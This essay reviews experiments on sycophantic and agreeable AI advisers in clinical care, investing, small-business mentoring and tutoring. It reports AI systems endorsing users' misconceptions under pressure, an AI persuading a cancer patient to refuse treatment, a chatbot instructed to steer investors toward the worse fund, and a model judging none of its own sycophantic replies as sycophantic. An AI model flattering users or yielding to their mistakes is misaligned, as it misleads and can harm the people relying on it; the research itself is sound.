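Expert reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71) appropriate in notes from the AI group. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* treats this as an improvement in decisions. That may be right, but the reviewers saw only the notes, and the tool may have improved those more than the care.

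Clinicians' responses to the red alerts suggest that they trusted the tool too little, and in a busy clinic, ignoring good advice may do more harm than accepting bad advice. In a sample of 1,000, experts rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered 72% of these choices unjustified.

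*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China. PreA interviewed patients for about three and a half minutes before they saw a specialist, and wrote a report for the specialist to read. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA on their own, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist, who then received a report giving only the patient's age and sex.

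Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used the chatbot alone, 28.7% less than the 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. Patients also found it easier to communicate with the specialist (3.99 against 3.44 out of 5). These results concern the consultation process and patients' experience, and the trial didn't establish whether the diagnoses were more often right.

Tao and colleagues checked whether specialists were simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions. A computer model could not reliably distinguish the notes on patients who had used PreA from the notes on those who hadn't, which the researchers take as strong evidence against copying. It is good evidence against widespread copying, but a specialist who accepted a wrong suggestion for one patient in 50 would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes. The trial also varied only whether patients had access to PreA,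 so we don't know what would happen if a patient talked a sycophantic chatbot into a mistaken diagnosis and the chatbot passed it on to the specialist.

### Patients deciding what care to seek

Patients who consult a chatbot at home have no specialist to check its answer. Bean and colleagues studied whether chatbots help members of the public work out what might be wrong and what care to seek. Lopez and colleagues summarize this line of research as showing that people may do no better with a model's help, even when the model does very well alone. Bean and colleagues varied whether people had access to a chatbot, not how agreeable it was, so sycophancy is only one possible reason for a lack of improvement. Other possible reasons are that people leave out an important symptom or fail to pick the right suggestion out of several.

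Agreement may matter more for patients who already have a theory about their illness. Manoranjan and colleagues recount the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025, an AI convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. Two doctors who had written a study the AI cited told his son that the AI was wrong, but Riley still refused the treatment. He changed his mind too late and died of the cancer. He might have refused treatment without the AI too, but his case shows why a test that asks people with no prior opinion to interpret a list of symptoms could miss the most serious harm.

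## Investing and running a business

Some financial choices have a clear right answer, which makes it easy to see whether advice helped. If two funds track the same index, the one that costs less overall is the better buy. Conlon and Schwardmann's thirty tasks included portfolio and savings choices, but the financial experiments described here mostly vary whether the advice is right or who gives it. A small laboratory study of advisers with different personalities comes closest to testing agreeableness.

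### A cheerful adviser and a cautious one

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) asked people at a university to play an investor, such as one who wants steady dividends from established companies. Participants read a short story about the investor, answered an AI adviser's questions in that role, discussed four stocks with the adviser, and then ranked the stocks. The researchers compared each ranking with a financial expert's, which was based on how many of the investor's three preferences each stock met.

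Each of the 31 people with usable data tried two advisers that ran on the same small language model. The "extroverted" adviser was instructed to be high in extroversion, agreeableness and openness, and low in conscientiousness and neuroticism. The "conscientious" adviser was instructed to be the opposite on all five traits.

| | Extroverted | Conscientious |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the expert's ranking (1 is perfect, 0 is no relation) | 0.12 | 0.26 |
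| Willingness to use the adviser (out of 7) | 5.46 | 4.89 |
| Overall satisfaction (out of 7) | 5.58 | 5.27 |

Participants were significantly more willing to use the extroverted adviser (p = 0.005), and this result would remain significant after correcting for the study's seven rating questions. Satisfaction did not differ significantly.

The evidence that the extroverted adviser led to worse rankings is much weaker, and Takayanagi and colleagues report no test of that difference. People who rank four stocks at random score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.58. If the real scores varied that much and each person's two scores were unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be roughly −0.15 to +0.43. The difference is also small, since swapping two neighbouring stocks in a perfect ranking lowers the score by more (0.2).

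Even a clear difference would not have shown that agreeableness was to blame, because the advisers differed in all five traits. An adviser told to be careless might give worse advice however friendly it was. The extroverted adviser used more positive words, and the researchers who read the conversations found that it tended to overlook serious drawbacks. But it was enthusiastic about the stocks, and the participants, who were playing a role, had few opinions of their own for it to agree with. The study therefore supports the claim that people can prefer a cheerful adviser that helps them no more than a cautious one, but it only suggests that the cheerful adviser helps them less.

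### Arguing against a misconception

In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot openly disagrees. Participants rated ten statements from −100 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), without knowing that all ten were common misconceptions. One was that better-run companies are always better stocks to buy. Each participant then explained why they found their highest-rated statement convincing.

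In the second of three preregistered studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four activities before they rated that statement again:

| Activity | Change in belief compared with the unrelated task | Share whose belief grew stronger by at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | – | 10.8% |
| Writing down their own reasons | +0.8 points (not significant) | 19.6% |
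| Chatbot told to discuss the belief neutrally | +2.4 points (not significant) | 27.6% |
| Chatbot told to argue the opposite | −49.1 points | 8.3% |

The neutral chatbot barely changed the average, but it left more people surer of their mistake. Both can be true because if an extra 17 people in 100 each moved up by 15 points, the average would rise by only about 2.5.

According to Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, one of the researchers, So, has said that off-the-shelf models did little to correct beliefs partly because they are often sycophantic. That is possible, but the experiment doesn't show it. The chatbot was not a default assistant, because it had instructions to "maintain neutrality" and not to change anyone's mind in any direction. GPT-4o also agreed, on average, with several of the misconceptions when the researchers asked it about each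 one several times. Some participants may therefore have heard support for their belief because the chatbot was mistaken, not because it was sycophantic.

Unlike a candid assistant, the arguing chatbot had to persuade people of the opposite of whatever they believed, using arguments that finance professors had supplied. Every statement was false, so it was always right to disagree, but a candid assistant would first have to recognise the mistake. The 49 points are therefore better evidence of what correct disagreement can achieve than of what a candid chatbot would achieve on its own.

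The estimate may also be too high. The researchers excluded people who sent fewer than three relevant messages, but only from the group with the arguing chatbot. This removed 41 of the 185 people left in that group after the other checks. If those 41 had changed no more than people who did the unrelated task, the effect would have been about 38 points. That would still be large, but participants had just heard from the chatbot what the researchers wanted them to conclude.

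In the first study, the corrections were still visible ten days later among the 41% of participants who returned. Beliefs moved towards zero, so people became unsure rather than convinced of the opposite. Ross and colleagues measured only stated beliefs, so we don't know whether anyone sold a fund or changed a savings plan.

The third study varied how sophisticated the chatbot's arguments were. Arguments pitched well below a participant's level of knowledge changed beliefs by about 29 points less than arguments that matched it, and people found them less convincing. A chatbot can therefore disagree correctly and still fail to persuade if it seems to be talking down to the user. But this comparison is weak evidence, because only 44% of recruits in the matched group remained after exclusions, compared with 80% in the other group.

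Candour could also make people less willing to reveal the facts an adviser needs. Zaino describes other work by So in which people were less willing to share information with a financial adviser when their problem came from frivolous spending rather than a medical emergency. They were more willing to discuss embarrassing matters with an AI because they didn't expect it to judge them. An AI that criticised their spending might lose this advantage.

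### The same chatbot giving good and bad advice

Ross and colleagues' chatbot always argued for the truth. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had a chatbot argue for the right choice with some people and the wrong one with others. Of the 3,700 participants in their online experiment at the University of Bayreuth, 2,300 were investors and the rest played advisers or banks.

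Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how much of it to put into an index fund every time. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%. The final value is proportional to the amount left after both fees:

final value ∝ (amount invested − purchase fee) × (1 − percentage fee)

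Someone who invests 45 units keeps the equivalent of 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 with fund A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 with fund B, so fund A is better. For someone who invests all 100, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2, so fund B is better. The better fund switches from A to B between 66 and 67 units, regardless of how the index performs or how much risk the person likes.

The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5 mini, had instructions to steer the investor subtly towards one fund, chosen at random. It was capable of giving good advice, since it picked the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers asked neutrally.

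Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so with each kind of adviser:

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, paid a commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser, paid a commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

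The chatbot lowered the share of right choices by 29 percentage points when it promoted the worse fund, and raised it by slightly less, 24 points, when it promoted the better one. People rated their satisfaction with the neutrally presented chatbot at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. They therefore had some sense of whether the advice was good, but still rated it favourably when it led many of them to the wrong fund.

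Greubel and colleagues varied whether the advice was right, not whether it agreed with the investor. However, we can estimate the effect of agreement from the choices people made without advice. Most people chose fund B, which has the lower percentage fee, whether or not it suited them. As a result, 88% of those who invested at least 67 units chose correctly, but only 28% of those who invested less did.

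A chatbot promoting the right fund raised the share of smaller investors choosing it from 28% to 74%, and the share of larger investors from 88% to 95%. If the chatbot had instead backed the fund each person already favoured, and this had changed nobody's mind, both shares would have stayed where they started. The smaller investors, who more often needed correcting, would have missed an improvement of 46 percentage points, compared with 7 for the larger investors.

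The stakes were tiny, which may have made people easier to persuade. At the index's average return, choosing the wrong fund would have cost someone who invested everything about 6 pence, and nobody would have lost more than about 9 pence on average. A person choosing a pension fund has far more reason to check the adviser's arithmetic, but real fees are often more complicated than the two in this experiment, so checking would be harder.

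Ordinary chatbots have no instruction to promote a particular fund, and their financial advice may often be sound. Stanford's business school describes a simulation in which virtual people followed the advice that ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave in answer to real people's questions. The advice moved them towards habits economists recommend, such as spending less during their working years and saving for hard times. MIT Sloan reports that in a simulation of this kind, the advice improved when the questions were phrased in an academic way. But virtual people always follow the advice, so a simulation can't show whether a chatbot's agreement would change what real savers do.

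### Does it matter who gives the advice?

In the Bayreuth experiment, telling investors that the chatbot belonged to a bank that might have a financial interest in their choice made no significant difference. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment on sponsored products in which disclosing the sponsorship didn't significantly reduce a chatbot's influence. Warnings about sycophancy also had no clear effect on people's judgment.

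The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) describes AI as more persuasive than human financial advisers throughout the study. The evidence supports this well for untrained advisers, but the comparison with professionals used only 200 investors, and the difference was not statistically significant when the AI and the professionals both promoted the worse fund.

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, found that people were more likely to follow advice when a human was involved in giving it. The researchers recruited customers at two branches of a large German savings bank in autumn 2021 and obtained usable data from 130 of them. Each customer decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans to private borrowers, first alone and then with advice. The loans were real and had already been repaid or had defaulted.

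The AI predicted defaults from seven facts about each loan, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate. It was not a chatbot and had no information about the customer's opinion, so it could not be sycophantic. The joint advice came from 27 bankers who made their own recommendations after seeing the AI's risk ratings. Their recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI's advice and the joint advice were each right on seven of the ten loans shown to customers.

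Customers were randomly assigned to one of three groups: advice from the AI alone, joint advice from a banker and the AI, or the same joint advice described as coming only from a banker. On the four loans for which the first two groups received identical advice, customers followed it in 68% of decisions when it came from the AI alone and 79% when a banker was involved. Across all ten loans, the adjusted difference was 15.5 percentage points. Customers who thought the joint advice came only from a banker followed it about as often as those who knew the AI was involved, so customers don't seem to have been counting on the banker and the AI to correct each other.

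This need not contradict the Bayreuth result. The human advisers there had to compose their own arguments in a live chat, and investors knew the advisers might earn a commission. The bank's customers read short recommendations that differed mainly in who was said to have produced them. AI may therefore be better at arguing, and people may find advice more reassuring when it is attributed to a human. In an online follow-up with 87 people, Yang and colleagues found signs that emotional trust explained the banker's influence better than a belief that the advice was more accurate.

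Yang and colleagues estimate that involving a banker raised customers' final payoffs by 45%. This probably overstates the gain, because they analysed the logarithm of the payoff plus one, which gives great weight to payoffs near zero. If failed loans repaid nothing, avoiding a failed loan in 8 more of every 100 decisions would produce the 45% estimate but save only about €8 for every €100 available to invest. Customers gained from following the advice more often because it was mostly right, and they would have lost money by trusting worse advice as much.

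The experiment involved real customers and a real bank, but the researchers supplied the task and the money. They chose 20 participants by lottery and paid each for one of their twenty decisions, an average of €107.65. So each decision had less than a 1% chance of determining a payment, and participants could not lose their own savings.

### An AI mentor for Kenyan businesses

The owners in Otis and colleagues' Kenyan experiment were making decisions about businesses they depended on. The typical participant was 26 years old and had been running a business for about a year. Those with the AI mentor, which ran on GPT-4, could ask it unlimited questions over WhatsApp. One coffee seller asked how to politely refuse customers who wanted credit.

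The researchers combined weekly and monthly revenues and profits, as reported by the owners, into one measure of performance. In the 2024 version of their paper, Otis and colleagues estimated these effects over the two months after the mentor became available:

| Business owners | Effect of the AI mentor | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 SD | −0.06 to +0.16 |
| Below-median performance at the start | −0.09 SD | −0.15 to −0.03 |
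| Above-median performance at the start | +0.19 SD | −0.02 to +0.38 |

The mentor's average effect was small and not statistically significant. After it became available, monthly profits averaged 25,987 Kenyan shillings for businesses with the mentor and 25,699 for those without it. But the mentor seems to have lowered revenues and profits by 8 to 10% at weaker businesses and raised them by about 15% at stronger ones.

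The researchers had planned this split in advance and based it on performance before the experiment, so each half still has a fair control group. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain. In the version published in *Management Science*, the p-value after correction for multiple tests was 0.02 for the weaker businesses' loss and 0.09 for the stronger businesses' gain. The difference between the two groups was also significant (p = 0.02). But two months is a short time, and an investment that reduces profits at first may pay off later.

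In 2024, the researchers suggested that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. To explain the split, the later version instead emphasises that the mentor's advice was of mixed quality, and that owners differed in how well they chose among its suggestions and carried them out. For example, the researchers say that a generic suggestion to cut prices might hurt a business, while a suggestion that a gaming shop rent out new accessories might help it.

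Suppose the mentor makes five suggestions that would change profits by −10%, −5%, 0%, +5% and +10%. On average, an owner who picks one at random gains nothing, one who can identify the two best and picks either gains 7.5%, and one who picks either of the two worst, perhaps because cutting prices is easy, loses 7.5%. The same mentor can help one group and harm the other, with no average effect. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not randomize which suggestions owners received or how well they could judge them.

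### Could agreement explain the split?

The trial didn't vary how agreeable the mentor was, but agreement could still have contributed to the results if weaker owners brought worse plans and the mentor helped carry them out. The mentor had instructions to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions and explain their benefits, which left little room for advising someone to drop a plan. One owner wanted to supply T-shirts to a school that already had several suppliers and asked how to succeed. Marketing tips would have helped the owner pursue the plan without questioning it. A candid adviser might have asked whether the school needed another supplier.

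But owners without a mentor may pursue the same bad plans, so agreement could have caused the losses only if it made weaker owners invest more, persist longer or stop checking their figures. That is plausible, but the researchers' explanation doesn't depend on it. A struggling owner who cuts prices because the mentor suggested it is acting on a new idea rather than one the owner already had and the mentor approved.

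If agreement caused the losses, they should be largest among owners who brought the mentor a poor plan and heard it supported. Losses caused by mixed-quality advice should instead be largest among owners who adopted poor suggestions they hadn't considered before. Researchers could look for these patterns in the WhatsApp conversations, but owners who describe a plan may differ in other ways from those who ask an open question. Randomly giving some owners a mentor instructed to question weak plans would be a much better test.

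## Learning with an assistant that agrees or gives in

Unlike a business owner, who can consult an AI mentor all day, a student usually has to take exams without one. Researchers therefore have to measure how well students work with a chatbot separately from how well they do later without it.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial with 165 pupils in British schools that shows how different the two measurements can be. Pupils who got a maths question wrong received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with an AI tutor whose messages a human tutor checked before they were sent. They then tried the same question again, and later moved on to a new topic.

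| Help after a mistake | Right on the second attempt | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| AI tutor, checked by a human | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Pupils with the AI tutor were 28 percentage points ahead of those with hints immediately after the help, and 10 points ahead on the next topic. We expect some drop, because the old explanation isn't enough for the new topic. A study that tested pupils only right after the help would have shown mainly that they can follow an explanation they have just read.

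An assistant can accommodate a student in two ways. Suppose a pupil believes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The assistant can tell her that she is right, which is sycophancy. Or, if she asks for the answer, it can give her 5/6 and spare her the work. That usually isn't sycophancy, because 5/6 is correct and nobody has flattered her. The consequences differ too:

| | Homework done with the assistant | Later test without it |
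|---|---|---|
| Assistant confirms the mistake | Wrong | Probably the same mistake |
| Assistant hands over the answer | Right | Depends on whether she worked out why |

A teacher who marks the homework will notice a confirmed mistake, but a copied answer looks like success until the test.

### Confirming a misconception

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes that a chatbot confirms. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to fix two short programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each program, such as badly unbalanced data. Each student used a more sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. The researchers balanced the order and the pairings of chatbot and program.

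Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before either answered, another model with access to the solutions gave it a list of the student's apparent misconceptions. The less sycophantic chatbot had no further instructions and tended to correct the listed mistakes, while the other was told to be sycophantic. When the researchers tested both on 80 questions containing mistakes, a judge model rated the sycophantic chatbot more validating 90% of the time and the other more accurate 68% of the time. On open questions that contained no mistake, the two did not differ significantly.

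Students first wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program. They then rated 12 statements about it from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), worked with the chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes, and rated the statements again.

| | Less sycophantic chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible improvement in the program | 49% | 5% |
| Share of working time spent on overreliance | 3% | 47% |
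| Beliefs that were wrong at the start | Improved significantly | No significant change |

In the first row, 0% is the score of the broken program and 100% is the score with all four errors repaired. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 72 points for the difference, so there is clearly an effect, but its size is uncertain. The 5% average for students with the sycophantic chatbot is not significantly different from zero, so they may not have improved the program at all on average. Bo and colleagues had no group that worked without a chatbot, so we don't know whether agreement made students do worse than they would have alone.

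Students asked both chatbots mistaken questions at similar rates and relied on them about equally often, so the difference probably came from the chatbots' answers. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot a mistaken question, received irrelevant code, and spent several exchanges trying to make it run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards. Correction didn't always work. The less sycophantic chatbot told another student that a program was overfitting (learning its training data too closely), but the student kept denying it and then rated the chatbot as unreliable.

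The results on beliefs are closer to a measure of learning, but they are more mixed. The number of statements that students judged correctly did not differ significantly between the chatbots. The chatbots did differ on a score that averages students' confidence, counting it as positive when students were right and negative when they were wrong. This score improved only with the less sycophantic chatbot.

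Bo and colleagues describe this as better calibration, but the score can't establish that. If a student is right about 7 of the 12 statements and moves from 50 to 100 on every one, her score doubles from about 8 to 17, although she is now certain of five wrong answers. The separate result for beliefs that started out wrong is more convincing, because any improvement there means students became less sure of their mistakes or gave them up. All the statements concerned the program students had just worked on, so the results don't show whether they would spot the same error in another program a month later.

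Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) did not notice the difference in agreeableness. Twelve noticed no difference at all, and five mentioned something else, such as formatting. Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. They noticed that the less sycophantic one offered more alternative ideas and that their program had improved more with it, but some attributed this to their own questions. One student who did worse with the sycophantic chatbot blamed their own uninformed questions. This makes the problem hard for novices to fix, because students who blame their questions will try to ask better ones instead of looking for a franker adviser.

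Sycophancy seemed to do less damage to students who used AI often. It lowered the final confidence score by about 22 points among lighter users and 4 among heavier ones. The study had 24 students, so this is only a hint. The analysis also had no separate term for how often students used AI, so it can't distinguish heavier users resisting sycophancy from heavier users doing better on the quiz in general.

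The experiment probably exaggerates how much a franker chatbot would help in ordinary use. An ordinary assistant doesn't receive a list of the user's misconceptions from a model that has seen the solutions. The researchers also encouraged students to state their theories, because in pilot tests students who just asked what was wrong with the code got similar answers from both chatbots, having stated no belief for either to agree with.

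### Handing over the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two chatbots based on GPT-4 with no chatbot among nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. It is the main experiment on assistants that give answers on request. The experiment ran in about 50 classrooms in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

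In each session, pupils first practised problems on material they had covered in class. Everyone had the textbook and their notes. One group also had "GPT Base", which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and another had "GPT Tutor", which used teachers' input and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, gave hints instead of answers. Then all the pupils put everything away and took an exam.

| | Practice score compared with no chatbot | Exam score compared with no chatbot |
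|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These percentages are relative to the scores of pupils without a chatbot. If those pupils had averaged 30 marks out of 100 on both parts, pupils with GPT Base would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and pupils with GPT Tutor 68 in practice and about 30 in the exam.

Pupils who used GPT Tutor, which was designed to protect learning, more than doubled their practice scores, but none of this gain showed up in the exam. Their practice scores would therefore have been a very poor guide to what they had learned. Pupils' own impressions of their learning were no more reliable. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that pupils often asked GPT Base for solutions and copied them, but did not think this had reduced their learning.

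Copying is a likely explanation for the loss, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the chatbot's errors. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in using teachers' input as well as in giving hints, and that input may have made its help more accurate. The Hechinger Report notes that the ordinary chatbot's errors may have contributed to the poor exam results. Pupils could have done badly because they copied wrong methods or because they copied right ones without understanding them.

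Lost practice may also make people give up sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help improved people's performance in maths and reading. When the help ended, the participants were less persistent and did worse.

### Why the Turkish experiment is close to a test of agreeableness

The Turkish experiment comes closest to a field test of an accommodating assistant. Pupils studied material from their own course, and the two chatbots used the same model, but one gave in to requests that the other was designed to resist. The experiment also included a control group with no chatbot and a test taken without help, which most experiments on agreeableness lack.

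Giving in to a request is different from agreeing with a belief. A pupil who types in a problem and asks for the solution has made no claim for the chatbot to agree with, but a correct solution can still harm her learning. A candid assistant might also give her the solution, unless someone had told it that the goal was learning. And a tutor that gives only hints could still be sycophantic, for example by praising a wrong step and offering a hint that builds on it.

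An assistant that gives pupils the answers may also need a different remedy from one that agrees with their mistakes. Making GPT Base more willing to contradict pupils would have done little for those who copied its solutions. Telling Bo's sycophantic chatbot to give only hints might have led students towards the same wrong repair, but more slowly. The Turkish result is good evidence that help which pleases a pupil during practice can hurt her exam performance, but it doesn't measure the harm done when an assistant endorses her mistakes.

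### Tutoring trials from 2026

Later trials give some idea of how much AI tutors can help, but none of those below varied how agreeable the tutor was or how readily it gave answers.

*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI, 2026) compared maths lessons that used Gemini with standard lessons in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Over about eight weeks, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons, with pupils working in pairs. Scores on tests run by an outside firm rose by 0.26 SD more than scores in the standard classrooms (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49).

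Gemini was not very accommodating in these lessons. About 76% of its messages asked questions to guide the pupils, and only 2% gave direct solutions. Pupils rarely asked for answers, perhaps because teachers had set the goals and prepared the opening questions. The trial therefore measured the effect of a whole package, including the teachers' plans and the work in pairs. Stronger pupils benefited more. The published estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 SD for a pupil who started one SD above the average, but only 0.06 SD for a pupil who started one SD below it.

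In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found smaller benefits in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils in randomly chosen grades spent their remedial maths sessions on Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that withheld answers. Pupils in the other grades had the usual remedial lessons, which often included other maths software. The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about as much as earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

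One reason may be that pupils hardly used the tutor. They messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat's *Do kids actually use AI tutors* reports that some pupils tried to get the tutor to give them the correct answers.

A tutor that never gives in can't teach students who stop talking to it. In the British trial, human tutors edited or rewrote about a quarter of the AI's draft messages, most often to change the pace, because pupils who had already found the answer grew frustrated with further questions. Giving in a little may sometimes be good teaching. But neither trial randomized how much the tutor withheld, so we don't know whether a more accommodating version would have kept pupils' attention or just let them copy.

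Oreopoulos and Low describe a smaller experiment in the same Tennessee district, in which AI help made pupils more likely to answer the next question correctly. The effect on a short test a week later was positive but small and imprecisely estimated.

In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,383 people to spend an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. Before and after that hour, participants took practice versions of one section of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The tutors could not see the questions on the second test, and participants answered them without help.

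People with an AI tutor improved by 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and two extra right answers out of 27. They improved by 0.6 points less than people with a human tutor, a difference small enough for the researchers to call the two equivalent across both sections, but not on the verbal section alone. The comparison with videos probably overstates the benefit of all the tutors, because an hour of practising alone would also have helped. The AI tutors differed in their underlying model and how much it reasoned. Some may have been more agreeable than others, but the researchers did not vary agreeableness separately from the models' other differences.

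### How often models accept students' mistakes

The harm from assistants endorsing students' mistakes depends partly on how often they do it. In an early test, *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) gave five OpenAI models about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. In some versions, a simulated student mentioned a wrong answer, and in others the right one. For the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 15 percentage points and a right one raised it by about as much. For GPT-4o, the total gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions was about 8 points. The students who most need help, those who don't know the answer, would therefore get worse help than those who do.

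Those models are now old. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested two more recent ones, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in short conversations about maths, economics, computing and the sciences. A simulated student states a misconception, the model replies, the student presses it to agree, and the model replies again. The researchers scored only the second reply. The table shows how often it endorsed the misconception or blurred the correction:

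| How the student pressed the model | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Said that her notes or teacher agreed with her | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked not to be told that she was wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Defended the mistake with advanced jargon that didn't fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |

Both models gave in about 14% of the time overall. GPT-5.2 gave in more often to students who might be hurt by being contradicted, and Claude to students who sounded sophisticated. How confident the student seemed made little difference in most cases.

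The true rate may be higher. Two AI judges scored each reply, and the researchers settled their disagreements. In a sample of 98 replies that both judges had passed, the researchers found 10 that were sycophantic. If that share held for all the passed replies, the overall rate would be about 23%. It can be hard to tell a kind correction from a kindly worded reply that gives in, and the judges had very different thresholds. As a judge, GPT-5.2 marked none of its own replies as sycophantic.

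As Kasneci and Kasneci point out, these tests measure models' replies, not what students learn. No student read the replies. Every simulated student also pressed the model to accept a mistake, which real students may seldom do. A 14% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that 14% of students leave with a false belief. Some would discover the mistake by checking the textbook or in class the next day.

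In *The Hidden Cost Of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene tracked errors from people's initial answers into an AI assistant's advice and then into their final answers. The 60 participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with the assistant. When a participant's errors carried over into the AI's advice, both the advice and the participant's final ranking were worse. A lesson on how AI works and how to prompt it made the assistant less likely to copy a wrong ranking directly, but did not stop errors from carrying over. The researchers did not randomize how sycophantic the assistant was, so participants who made more errors at the start may have ended with worse rankings regardless of its advice.

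## When users prefer the adviser that helps them less

People in an international survey named truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they wanted from AI, according to Naveed and Fain. But users don't always favor a more truthful assistant after talking with it. The table lists experiments that varied how agreeable or flattering an assistant was and measured both users' opinion of it and an outcome. Each row gives the effect of the more agreeable version compared with the less agreeable one.

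| Study | Comparison | Approval | Outcome | Did they move together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, scripted replies | Siding with the poster or against | Rated quality +0.64 points | Judgments further from the forum's verdict | Apart |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Sycophantic or opposing | Rated quality +0.46 points | Willingness to repair −0.49 points | Apart, if the user was at fault |
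| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Sycophantic or neutral | More helpful and understanding | Satisfaction with social life −0.20 SD | Apart |
| Rathje and colleagues | Agreeable or disagreeing | More enjoyable | More extreme political views | Unclear, as the views have no right answer |
| Takayanagi and colleagues | Extroverted or conscientious | Willingness to use +0.57 out of 7 | Match with expert ranking 0.14 lower, untested | Unclear |
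| Alsaiari and colleagues | Praise or neutral tone | +0.41 stars out of 5 | No detectable difference in quality | Only approval moved |
| Naveed and Fain | Default or objective | Satisfaction +0.64 out of 5 | No detectable difference in emails | Only approval moved |
| Naveed and Fain | Hard-sycophantic or default | No significant difference | No detectable difference in emails | Neither moved |
| Bo and colleagues | More or less sycophantic | About equally helpful and enjoyable | 44 points less of the possible improvement | Only the outcome moved |
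| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic or default | Usefulness −0.07 out of 5 | Less convergence; accuracy not clearly different | Not detectably |

Approval rose in seven of the ten rows, but none of these experiments found that people clearly preferred an assistant that also clearly worsened their performance on a task with a right answer. Bo's students were the most clearly harmed, and they rated the two chatbots about equally. Where approval rose and outcomes worsened, the outcome was a forum's opinion, an intention or a feeling. Naveed and Fain also measured approval and outcomes in different people.

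The table therefore supports the claim that ratings are a poor guide to whether an assistant helped. It gives weaker support to the claim that people generally prefer worse advice. Even so, Bo's experiment shows a problem for companies that rely on ratings, because students' helpfulness ratings barely reflected a large difference in their work.

### Why extra agreement wins no extra approval

In the rows where sycophancy was added to a default model, users' approval did not rise. The gains come from rows that compare a sycophantic assistant with one that opposed users, stayed neutral, praised them less or was more cautious.

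One explanation, which Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, is that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of validation they enjoy most. Naveed and Fain's tests of feedback are consistent with this. When a user said they really liked a piece of work, feedback became more positive in 94.7% of untied comparisons for the default model, 90.4% for the hard-sycophantic persona and 65.2% for the objective one. Instructing the model to flatter therefore didn't increase sycophancy on this measure.

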